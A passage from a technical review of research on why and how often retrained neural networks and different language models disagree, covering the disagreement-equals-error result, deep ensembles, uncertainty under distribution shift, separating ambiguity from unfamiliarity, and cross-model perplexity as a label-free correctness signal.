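Copies of ResNet-18 disagreed with each other on test images about as often as they were wrong, and so did copies of the MLP-Mixer. Two networks that are each wrong on a share $e$ of items can disagree on any share from 0 to $2e$. Nakkiran and Bansal had already found in 2020 that the rate of disagreement was close to $e$ for pairs of models trained on separate datasets, as described in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021). Their finding held for neural networks, decision trees and other kinds of classifier.

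Jiang and colleagues gave both networks the same training data and changed only the starting weights or the order of the examples. The disagreement rate fell only slightly, which is less than one would expect. The table shows their averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| What differed between copies | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error of the votes |
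|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of examples | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

If this equality always held, one could measure a model's error rate without labeled test data by training a second copy and counting how often the two disagree.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds if the votes of the whole ensemble are calibrated. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and take all the items on which a share $q$ of the copies votes for A. As before, two copies picked at random disagree on each of these items with probability $2q(1-q)$.

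Calibration means that A is the true answer on a share $q$ of these items. On those, a random copy is wrong with probability $1-q$. On the remaining share $1-q$, where B is true, it is wrong with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore

$$P(\text{error}) = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

If 80% of the copies vote for A, both rates are 0.32. The two rates match for every value of $q$, so they also match over the whole dataset.

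The argument extends to any number of answers. Let $q_k$ be the share of copies that vote for answer $k$ on an item. Two copies agree with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$, and a random copy is right with probability $q_Y$, where $Y$ is the true answer. If answer $k$ is true on a share $q_k$ of the items on which it gets that share of the votes, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q_Y] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k \mathbf{1}[Y=k]\,q_k\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k q_k^2\Bigr],$$

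so copies agree with each other as often as they agree with the truth.

The condition concerns the votes of many copies, not the confidence that any one network reports. Vote share needs to match the truth only when all the answers are pooled, not for each answer separately. When the match is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error in the last column of the table. In these experiments the gap was about a third of that limit or less. The votes of two copies are badly calibrated, with a calibration error above 0.4, and Jiang and colleagues could not explain why a single pair of networks still usually gives a good estimate.

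Kirsch and Gal objected in a 2022 note on the paper that an ensemble's calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when an error estimate would be most useful. They added that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels. Jiang and colleagues concede that this defeats the purpose unless one already knows the votes are calibrated, but they say calibration seems safe to assume when the test data resemble the training data.

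Disagreement can underestimate error even there. Copies of the vision transformer in Somepalli and colleagues' study disagreed on 13.1% of ordinary test images but were wrong on 24.5%, so someone relying on disagreement would have estimated their accuracy at 87% instead of 75%. By the theorem, the calibration error of the copies' votes must have been at least about 0.11. This result may differ from Jiang and colleagues' because they tested networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, while copies of a network that fits its data poorly may all make the same mistakes.

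### From rates to single items

The equality concerns rates over a dataset, and it usually fails for single items. If 80% of the copies predict A on an item and the rest predict B, two random copies disagree with probability 0.32. But a random copy is wrong with probability 0.2 if A is correct and 0.8 if B is correct. The error rate averages 0.32 only over many such items, when A is correct for 80% of them.

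Nakkiran and Bansal considered a simpler explanation, that every item is either so easy that all copies get it right or so hard that each copy guesses at random among the possible answers. The equality would then hold for each item, but their data ruled this out. According to Jiang and colleagues, many items had more disagreement than error, many others had more error than disagreement, and the differences cancelled out.

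When the first of two copies with the same error rate is wrong, the second may be right, repeat the wrong answer or give a different wrong answer. The copies' disagreement rate equals their error rate exactly when, in these cases, the second copy is right as often as it repeats the wrong answer. If the two rates are equal and there are only two possible answers, the second copy therefore repeats half of the first copy's errors.

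Suppose each copy is wrong on 10% of such items. The copies then disagree on 10%, are both wrong on 5% and are both right on 85%. Each is wrong on half of the items where they disagree but on only 5.6% of the rest. Disagreement is a strong warning sign in this case, but half of each copy's errors are on items where the two agree.

None of this depends on why the copies disagree, since the same vote share can come from a small margin or a large spread. The theorem also holds for any source of randomness and any test data, as long as the votes are calibrated on those data.

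### Errors that every copy makes

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) counted the errors shared by 13 retrained variants of ResNet-18 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some variants differed only in starting weights, data order or the random behaviour of the hardware. Others had a different optimiser or a changed architecture, so not all 13 were pure copies.

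All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If their errors had been independent, at their average rate of 31%, and all images had been equally difficult, they would all have been right on less than 1% of the images and all wrong on practically none. Nearly half of a typical network's errors (14.3 out of 31 percentage points) were on images that every other network also got wrong. Comparing these networks' answers might expose some of those errors, if the wrong answers differed, but it could not produce the right answer, because none of the networks gave it.

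Error consistency between pairs of networks was around 0.7, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. At 69% accuracy, this means that when one network is wrong, the other is also wrong about four times out of five. Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than switching on hardware randomness. Somepalli and colleagues also noted that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test data despite having very different decision boundaries. A network's design may therefore matter much more on blended images and other unusual inputs than on ordinary photographs.

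Meding and colleagues then removed the images that all networks got right or all got wrong. On the remainder, error consistency fell sharply and in many cases approached zero, as it would if chance decided which network was right. This fits the idea of a middle group of images on which small differences between models change the answer. Part of the fall comes from the selection itself, because on every removed image, any two networks were both right or both wrong. With only two equally accurate networks, the same procedure would leave a consistency of −1. Meding and colleagues reply that any two of the 13 networks could still have agreed on the images that remained.

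They also tested whether people can tell which images are hard for networks. Each participant looked at pairs of images, one that all the networks classified correctly and one that they all got wrong, and had to pick the easier one for a network. Participants were right 81% of the time on average, without access to the networks' activations. Much of what makes an image hard is therefore visible in the image, which makes it a shared signal in the terms of the probe experiments.

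Two networks can both be wrong in different ways. In *United We Stand*, Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023) trained five networks on the same data with different starting weights and batches, and counted how many of the five gave each wrong answer. In many of their settings, most wrong answers were given by only one or two of the five. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the majority of networks shared more of their errors. The networks agreed much more on right answers than on wrong ones.

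Some of that contrast is unavoidable, because there is only one right answer and there are many wrong ones. Stern and colleagues also deliberately added false labels to the training data to make the networks overfit, which probably made the wrong answers more varied than ordinary training would. The variation was still useful. They built a method that picks the answer with the most votes across all five networks and many stages of training, and in almost all their tests it prevented the loss of accuracy that overfitting otherwise causes.

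Their finding is compatible with that of Meding and colleagues, because copies can be wrong on the same images and still give different wrong answers. These images are contested but, like Myanmar in the table of capitals, are not in the disagreement subset.

### Confidence instead of answers

Lee's comparison defines disagreement in a third way. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each of the 12 models gives a confidence, the probability of its most probable label. The supplement to *Consensus vs. Controversy* defines raw disagreement as the standard deviation of the 12 confidences. Images with the highest values count as controversial and those with the lowest as consensus images. Lee found that disagreement was about 4.5 times as high on the controversial images as on the consensus images, and that models agreed more within a family than across families.

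This measure can miss contested images. If six models gave one label with a confidence of 0.99 and six gave another label with the same confidence, the standard deviation would be zero and the image would count as a consensus image. The standard deviation would also be zero if all 12 models were nearly undecided, each with a confidence of 0.51. Conversely, an image could count as controversial even though all 12 models chose the same label, if some had high confidence and others had low confidence.

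On consensus images, the models' confidence closely matched their accuracy. On controversial images they were overconfident, especially when their confidence was between 0.8 and 1. A model with a confidence of 0.9 is not near its own decision boundary, so it was not nearly undecided when it made these errors. This is only weak evidence against the claim that models are uncertain where they disagree, because Lee selected controversial images for their large standard deviation. That requires some models to be much more confident than others, so the selection guarantees some confident answers. We can infer little from this result about images selected because the models' answers differ.

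At least one of the 12 models was right on 98.6% of the consensus images and 89.7% of the controversial ones, so all 12 were wrong on 1.4% and 10.3% respectively. The supplement also states that all 12 were wrong on only 1.0% of controversial images, which contradicts the 10.3%, and that all 12 were right on only 9.7% of consensus images. The 1.0% and 9.7% figures make sense as shares of the whole dataset if each group contains a tenth of it. In that case, all 12 models were right on about 97% of the consensus images, and the supplement is wrong to conclude that most consensus images are not easy.

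Some shared errors may be mistakes in the official labels, not in the models' predictions. Lee flagged 2,271 images, or 4.5% of the dataset, on which at least 80% of the models agreed on a label other than the official one, with an average confidence of at least 0.6. These images could be mislabelled or show several objects, or the models could share a real mistake. Someone would have to look at the images to find out.

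## Experiments on shifted data: telling hard inputs from unfamiliar ones

In most of the retraining experiments, the test images came from the same source as the training images. Few of them were unfamiliar, so those experiments provide little evidence about how much disagreement unfamiliarity causes. Other researchers have tested networks on data that differ from the training data in known ways. Some of these shifts make a familiar kind of input harder, for example by blurring a photograph of a frog. Others introduce a new kind of input, such as letters for a network trained only on digits.

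### Deep ensembles and unknown classes

Ashuach and colleagues cite a paper from this group for their boundary explanation. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described a method that became standard. (Most citations give 2017, when the paper appeared at a conference.) They train five copies of a network on the whole training set, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and average the copies' probabilities. Giving each copy a different random sample of the data made the results worse.

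Each copy trains on a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true probabilities. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If A is right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 for A scores −0.61 on average, while an overconfident 0.9 scores −0.76.

On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten. The paper's main interest, though, is in inputs from unknown classes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits with letters, networks trained on house numbers with photographs of objects, and networks trained on dogs with everything else in ImageNet. No answer could be right in these tests, so they measured the entropy of the averaged prediction, which ought to be high.

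For digits, this entropy was low. For letters, it rose with the number of networks, and much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a cheaper method that randomly switches off parts of a single network. Only disagreement can explain this rise, because adding similar networks raises the expected total entropy only through mutual information. For example, if five networks each chose a different digit for the same letter with complete certainty, each network's entropy would be zero but the ensemble's would be 2.3 bits.

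So the paper is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause disagreement, but it has almost nothing on decision boundaries. The phrase "classification boundary" appears in a remark about adversarial training, an optional step that adds slightly altered examples to the training set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest that this step might not move the boundary much if the classes are well separated, but say they don't know whether that was the case.

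An appendix comes closer to the claim by showing the ordinary digits on which the networks disagreed most and least. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judge that disagreement captures "meaningful ambiguity". This fits the boundary explanation, but their judgment rests on a few pictures rather than a measurement. The letters in the same appendix show that unfamiliarity does not always cause disagreement. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that look unlike any digit.

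Even if unfamiliarity strongly increases disagreement, most contested items may still be familiar, because the proportion depends on how many unfamiliar items the test contains. Suppose models disagree on half of the unfamiliar items and 5% of the familiar ones. If 1% of all items are unfamiliar, about 9% of contested items are unfamiliar. If 20% are, the share is 71%. An ordinary test set is closer to the 1% case, so the boundary explanation may well be right for most of its contested items, though the 2016 experiments don't test this.

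Google PAIR's 2023 explainer, which Lakshminarayanan helped to write, would have been a better citation because it does describe disagreement as a widening of the decision boundary. It also warns that the way ensembles increase uncertainty is "deeply dependent on model architecture". In its interactive plot, moving one training point affects models with straight boundaries very differently from models whose boundaries can bend.

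### Confidence as the shift grows

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with other methods as the test data became less like the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They also used text from newsgroups that the networks had not trained on, and advertising data in which they replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones.

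As the shift grew, accuracy fell and every method's confidence became a worse guide to it. Ensembles did best on most measures, and in tests on CIFAR-10 an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of one with fifty. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides all of a network's scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on ordinary test images but much less well under heavy shift, and on the advertising data it did more harm than good.

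Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensembles did better simply because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in a single network and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy shift.

### Disagreement and the confidence of single networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) came to a different view of capacity in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. They began with the common belief that ensembles are more uncertain about shifted data because their members disagree more there. To test it, they split an ensemble's uncertainty in much the same way as the entropy decomposition does, but with variance:

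$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{Var}}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}U(p_k)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}, \qquad U(p) = 1-\sum_y p(y)^2.$$

Here $U(p)$ is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the prediction $p$ differ. If one member gives answer A a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the total uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.48 is disagreement.

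If unfamiliarity has an effect of its own, shifted images should more often produce confident splits like 0.99 against 0.01, so disagreement on them should be higher than on ordinary images with the same average member uncertainty. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten network designs trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, using five copies of each. The shifted images included newly collected versions of both datasets, images of the CIFAR-10 classes from another source, and artificially damaged images.

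Disagreement was higher on the shifted images overall. But among images with equal average member uncertainty, the difference almost vanished, falling to about 1% in the two main examples. Abe and colleagues describe the differences in the main text as small or not statistically significant in all cases, but their appendix includes a few large ones, such as for a DenseNet on images with the heaviest random noise. They give these exceptions less weight because they vary across networks and types of damage.

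This is better evidence for the boundary explanation than anything in the deep-ensembles paper. The copies disagreed more on these images because each was less sure of its own answer, as expected if the shift had moved the images closer to the copies' decision boundaries. Confident disagreements did not become more common than expected from the copies' own uncertainty.

This result is limited because all of the shifted sets contain the same classes as the training data, so none includes inputs from a new class, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. Matching images on average member uncertainty could also hide an effect of unfamiliarity. If an unfamiliar image makes every network less confident and more likely to disagree with the others, comparing it only with images that produce equally low confidence removes much of that effect. Abe and colleagues show only that, given the members'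 uncertainty, disagreement adds little information about whether an image is shifted.

That need not be true of every method. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, which can calculate its uncertainty about a curve exactly, to 25 points with horizontal positions between 0 and 5. It was much more uncertain about the curve between −5 and 0, where it had no data, even when comparing positions with the same amount of noise. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble are not a fair sample of the models the data allow, and they advise caution when using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

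They also test whether one larger network can replace an ensemble. They use the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. On every item, the averaged prediction has a lower Brier score than its members have on average, and the gap is exactly the variance of their predictions. If A is true, members that give A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 score 0.0002 and 1.9602, an average of 0.98, while their averaged prediction scores 0.5. The gap of 0.48 is the disagreement found above. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging should help on each item.

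Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single, wider network. The two were almost equally accurate, at 94.26% and 94.28% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% and 86.26% on CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected version. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal accuracy.

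A larger network thus tends to do better on the images where copies of a small network disagree. This may also explain why Ovadia and colleagues got no benefit from extra capacity. They doubled the width of a network, whereas Abe and colleagues picked a larger network that matched the ensemble's accuracy. A wider network is unlikely to replace an ensemble if the extra width doesn't make it more accurate.

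The same pattern held for accuracy over whole datasets. Across many single networks, accuracy on ordinary images predicts accuracy on shifted images closely, and ensembles fell on the same line, including those that mixed different designs. (The appendix prints identical regression figures for two different shifted versions of CIFAR-10, so one set is presumably a copying error.)

Disagreement could still help predict whether a given answer is right. The matched comparison was between shifted and ordinary images, not between right and wrong answers. Among images with equal average confidence, those with more disagreement might still be misclassified more often. The average member uncertainty came from five networks, so anyone who can calculate it can also measure disagreement.

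### Copies that end up in the same place

How much copies of a network disagree also depends on how they were trained. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) introduced a shift between the copies' training sets. They started two copies from the same weights and trained each on a different part of the data. In some runs, the parts contained different proportions of each class. With satellite images of land, the two copies saw the same scenes at different wavelengths of light.

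Hepburn and colleagues then tested whether the two copies had ended in the same basin, which is a connected region of weight settings with low loss (the quantity that training minimises). If $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the copies' weights and $L$ is the loss, the barrier between them is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\bigl((1-\lambda)\Theta_A+\lambda\Theta_B\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[L(\Theta_A)+L(\Theta_B)\bigr].$$

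The first term of the barrier is the highest loss on the straight line from one set of weights to the other. A barrier close to zero means the copies share a basin. Differences between the training sets could push the copies into separate basins, even when they processed their examples in matching order. Training on larger batches or changing the weights in smaller steps partly prevented this.

Copies in the same basin made the same mistakes more often than copies in different basins. Hepburn and colleagues counted these shared mistakes separately from cases where both copies were wrong in different ways, as M and N were on Myanmar. The training settings therefore affect which items the copies disagree on and which errors go unnoticed because the copies agree. The scale of the starting weights has the same effect in Young's formula.

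### Measuring ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately

If disagreement mixes the two causes, one can try to measure each directly. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) do this with a single network in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They measure ambiguity by the entropy of the network's output probabilities (softmax entropy) and unfamiliarity by feature density, which indicates how common the network's internal activations for an input were among the training examples.

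After training, they take each training example's features, the activations $z$ of the last convolutional layer, and fit one bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to each class. The density of a new input is

$$q(z)=\sum_y q(y)\,q(z\mid y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of training examples in class $y$ and $q(z\mid y)$ is the Gaussian for that class. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar, and its entropy then means little. If the density is high, the entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous or clear.

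Suppose each input has one feature and belongs to one of two equally common classes, A and B. The feature is centred at −1 in class A and at 1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The table shows three inputs, assuming the network's probabilities match these distributions.

| Feature | Density | Probability of B | Entropy (bits) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.00 | familiar and ambiguous |
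| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.13 | familiar and clear |
| 6 | 0.0000007 | 0.99999 | 0.0001 | unfamiliar |

A single network is most confident about the input at 6, which is far from any of its training data, so entropy alone would rate that input the best of the three.

The method works less well if the classes lie far apart. With centres at −3 and 3, an input at 0 is still perfectly ambiguous, but the density there is 45 times lower than at either centre, so the input might look unfamiliar. Mukhoti and colleagues criticise an earlier method for confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones, because it measures distance to the centre of each class. The same objection applies, less strongly, to their own density measure.

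Networks can also map unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues use networks with shortcut connections between layers and limit how much each layer can increase differences between inputs.

They tested the two measurements on Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible labels to the usual handwritten ones, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it could take any value on clothing. Feature density separated digits from clothing, but not clear digits from ambiguous ones. In two older designs without the precautions against collapse, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped. When they trained on increasingly large parts of Dirty-MNIST, density rose and entropy stayed about the same, which is what one would expect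 if more data reduce unfamiliarity but not ambiguity.

An active learning experiment shows why the distinction matters. The system started with 20 labelled digits, then repeatedly requested labels for the five images with the highest uncertainty and retrained. It chose from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels when the system measured uncertainty by feature density, but never rose much above 50% when it used softmax entropy. That lower accuracy would be expected if the system kept choosing ambiguous digits, which have no single right label.

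Mukhoti and colleagues also tried ensembles of three networks in this test. Choosing inputs by mutual information worked well, while choosing them by total entropy did worse than using feature density. Mutual information separated ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones fairly well here, though Abe and colleagues later urged caution. Counting different answers would probably not have separated them, because the count would have included near-ties on ambiguous digits.

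The distinction between hard and unfamiliar inputs matters much less on datasets without deliberate ambiguity. The next table shows how well four measures detected images from outside the training set, given as AUCs for ranking those images as more uncertain than familiar ones. The ensembles had five networks for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy, one network | Feature density, one network | Total entropy, ensemble | Mutual information, ensemble |
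|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

In the CIFAR-10 rows, one network's entropy is only a few points behind the best measure. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that total entropy is a good sign of unfamiliarity when hardly any of the familiar images are ambiguous, since little else could raise it. Near-ties are likely to be common in a set of contested items, so a single measure of uncertainty will be worse at separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity there than on an ordinary test set.

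They also prove that one network's entropy can rank items in the wrong order. If two inputs have the same total entropy but one has more mutual information, that input must have lower average member entropy, because total entropy is the sum of mutual information and average member entropy. At least one member must therefore be more confident about the input on which the members disagree more. Abe and colleagues' result does not contradict this, since they averaged the uncertainty of five networks before comparing images.

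The copies in an ensemble can also agree on inputs far from their training data. In an appendix on the two-moons problem, in which the points of two classes form interlocking crescents, Mukhoti and colleagues found that an ensemble's entropy was high only along the decision boundary. The copies had all extended the boundary in much the same way, so they agreed in regions with no training data. In that problem, nearly all the points they disagreed on would be near the boundary, and their disagreement would not identify the unfamiliar points.

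In the ImageNet row, no measure did much better than guessing on ImageNet-O, which contains images that classifiers easily mistake for familiar classes. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested the separation more broadly on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplementing a wide range of Bayesian and single-network methods. None produced a pair of estimates that each responded only to its own source of uncertainty. The methods did better at general tasks, such as deciding when to abstain, than at tasks that require isolating one source. Success on ambiguous digits therefore doesn't prove that a method will sort harder material correctly.

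### Splitting a rise in error

When a model's error rate is higher on new data, one can also estimate how much of the rise across the whole test set comes from hard items and how much from unfamiliar ones, without labelling each item. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky give a method for this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It divides the rise into three parts: a larger share of hard items of kinds that were common in training, a change in the right answers to familiar items, and poor performance on items that were rare or absent in training.

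Take a model with these invented error rates.

| Kind of item | Error rate | Share of old test | Share of new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy | 5% | 80% | 40% |
| Familiar and hard | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Unseen in training | 50% | 0% | 20% |

The error rate is 10% on the old test (4 points from easy items and 6 from hard ones) and 24% on the new one (2 points from easy items, 12 from hard ones and 10 from unseen ones). The familiar items in the new test are half easy and half hard, so their error rate is 17.5%. The harder mix of familiar items therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 14 extra points. Adding the unseen items raises the error rate from 17.5% to 24%, which accounts for the other 6.5.

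Right answers can also change, though they did not in this example. Almaty was the capital of Kazakhstan until 1997, so a model that learned from old text could fail on a familiar question. If changes like this raised the error rate on hard items to 40% in the new test, the total error would be 28%. The rise of 18 points would consist of 7.5 from the harder mix, 5 from changed answers and 5.5 from unseen items.

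These figures depend on the mix of familiar items one chooses as the halfway point, although their total does not. With two easy items for every hard one, the halfway error in the original example would be 13.3%. The harder mix would then account for only 3.3 of the 14 points, and the last part for the other 10.7.

Leaving out the third category hides the distinction altogether. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the standard two-way split,

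$$\text{rise in average loss} = \bigl(\operatorname{avg}_{\text{new}} h_{\text{old}} - \operatorname{avg}_{\text{old}} h_{\text{old}}\bigr) + \operatorname{avg}_{\text{new}}\bigl(h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}\bigr),$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the model's expected losses on an input under the old and new relation between inputs and outcomes, and each average runs over the old or the new inputs. The first part is the effect of a change in inputs, and the second is the effect of a change in outcomes. All 14 points in the example would count as a change in inputs, whether they came from hard items or unseen ones. The paper's own method goes on to search for subgroups in which performance fell sharply. An expert has to decide beforehand how large a subgroup and how large a fall would matter.

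Applying such splits to language models raises further problems. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) assumes that the old and new data cover the same range of inputs, which rules out unseen items by definition. It suggests applying the method to text through low-dimensional summaries, but says that analysing text directly needs more work. It also leaves measures such as AUC to future work. An error rate is an average over items, so one can add up the contributions of easy, hard and unseen ones, whereas AUC compares pairs of items, many of them of different kinds. The self-probe results of Ashuach and colleagues are AUCs, so even sorting their contested questions perfectly into hard and unfamiliar ones would not show directly how much each kind contributed to the self-probe's advantage.

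## Comparisons between language models: disagreement as a sign of error

Two retrained copies of a network have about the same accuracy, so when they disagree there is no reason to trust one more than the other. But language models from different companies can differ greatly in ability. If one answers 72% of questions correctly and another 24%, the stronger model is right and the weaker one wrong on at least 48% of the questions. Such disagreements mostly reflect gaps in the weaker model's knowledge.

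The companies also train on different data, although their sources overlap to an extent that outsiders can't measure. Models from different companies can still make the same errors. On the Helm leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no published connection between the two models.

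Agreement is harder to measure between language models than between image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Language models answer in free text, so one may write "Istanbul" and another "the city of Istanbul", and researchers need a way to decide whether those are the same answer.

### Scoring one model's answer with another model

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures disagreement without comparing two texts. One model, the generator, answers the question. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and that answer in a single pass without writing anything. At each position in the answer, the verifier assigns a probability to every possible token (a word or part of a word), including the one the generator chose.

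Let $x$ be the question, $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ the tokens of the generator's answer and $p_v$ the verifier's probabilities. Cross-model perplexity is

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(\hat y_t \mid x,\hat y_{<t})\Bigr),$$

which is one divided by the (geometric) average probability that the verifier gives the answer's tokens. Cross-model entropy is the average entropy of the verifier's predictions at the same positions:

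$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{z} p_v(z \mid x,\hat y_{<t})\log p_v(z \mid x,\hat y_{<t}),$$

where $z$ runs over all possible tokens.

Suppose the generator answers "Sydney", and each city is one token. If the verifier gives Sydney a probability of 0.05 and Canberra 0.95, the perplexity is 20 and the entropy is 0.29 bits. If the verifier gives 20 cities a probability of 0.05 each, the perplexity is still 20, but the entropy is 4.3 bits. High perplexity can therefore mean that the verifier puts most of its probability on another answer or that it spreads its probability over many answers. Entropy distinguishes these cases, but for a one-token answer it doesn't depend on which answer the generator gave. In the first case, it would still be 0.29 bits if the generator had answered "Canberra".

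Gorbett and Jana used seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They formed 14 or 15 pairs for each benchmark and tested them on up to 2,000 questions. The benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; TriviaQA, with and without a text containing the answer; and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity predicted the generator's errors with a mean AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the entropy of the generator's own predictions. The next table compares more methods, using only pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than five percentage points.

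| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking the verifier if the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether both models give the same answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
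| Semantic entropy (ten answers from the generator) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely one model's repeated answers vary in meaning. Checking whether the two models agree did better than cross-model perplexity on every benchmark, and much better on GSM8K. But this check requires the verifier to write its own answer, which can take 256 tokens on GSM8K. Gorbett and Jana estimate that methods that generate text need ten to a hundred times as much computation.

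Agreement is a yes-or-no signal, which makes its AUC easy to work out. Let $g_R$ be the chance that the verifier gives the same answer when the generator is right, and $g_W$ the chance that it repeats the answer when the generator is wrong. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g_R - g_W}{2}.$$

In the table of capitals, N gives four of M's six right answers and one of M's four wrong ones (Sydney), so N's agreement predicts M's correctness with an AUC of 0.71.

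This explains why agreement works so well on arithmetic. Two models rarely arrive at the same wrong number by accident, so $g_W$ should be small. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 90% of the GSM8K problems, predicted the errors of a small Llama model with an AUC of 0.985. An AUC that high requires $g_R$ to be at least 0.97, so Qwen must have solved nearly all the problems that the small model solved, presumably because they were easy.

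### Is the signal just a better-informed verifier?

In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. Part of the signal could therefore come from the verifier's greater accuracy, since the less accurate of two disagreeing models is more likely to be wrong.

Gorbett and Jana checked whether cross-model perplexity worked better when the verifier had a larger lead in accuracy. The correlation was 0.63 on TriviaQA with text but only 0.12 on MMLU. They conclude that diversity of training, rather than superior ability, matters on MMLU.

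Their results for individual pairs suggest the opposite. The AUC was at least 0.69 in all 11 MMLU pairs where the verifier was the larger Qwen or Llama model, the two most accurate models (72% and 62%). It was at most 0.58 in the four pairs with less accurate verifiers. The verifier's lead in accuracy over the generator hides this pattern because it also depends on the generator's accuracy. The smallest model, at 24%, was no better than guessing among four options, so even a poor verifier had a large lead over it.

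Two model pairs had almost equal accuracy on MMLU. Cross-model perplexity had an AUC of 0.58 in both, compared with 0.72 and 0.59 for the generator's own entropy. These results don't suggest that a different but equally able model helps, although two pairs are too few to rule it out.

The lowest AUC was 0.42, when Qwen checked Mistral's answers on TriviaQA with text. The two models' accuracies were within about one point of each other. Gorbett and Jana argue that a verifier which shares the generator's gaps in knowledge cannot expose its errors. That is plausible, but shared gaps alone should push the AUC towards 0.5, not below it. An AUC of 0.42 means that Qwen tended to give right answers lower probabilities than wrong ones.

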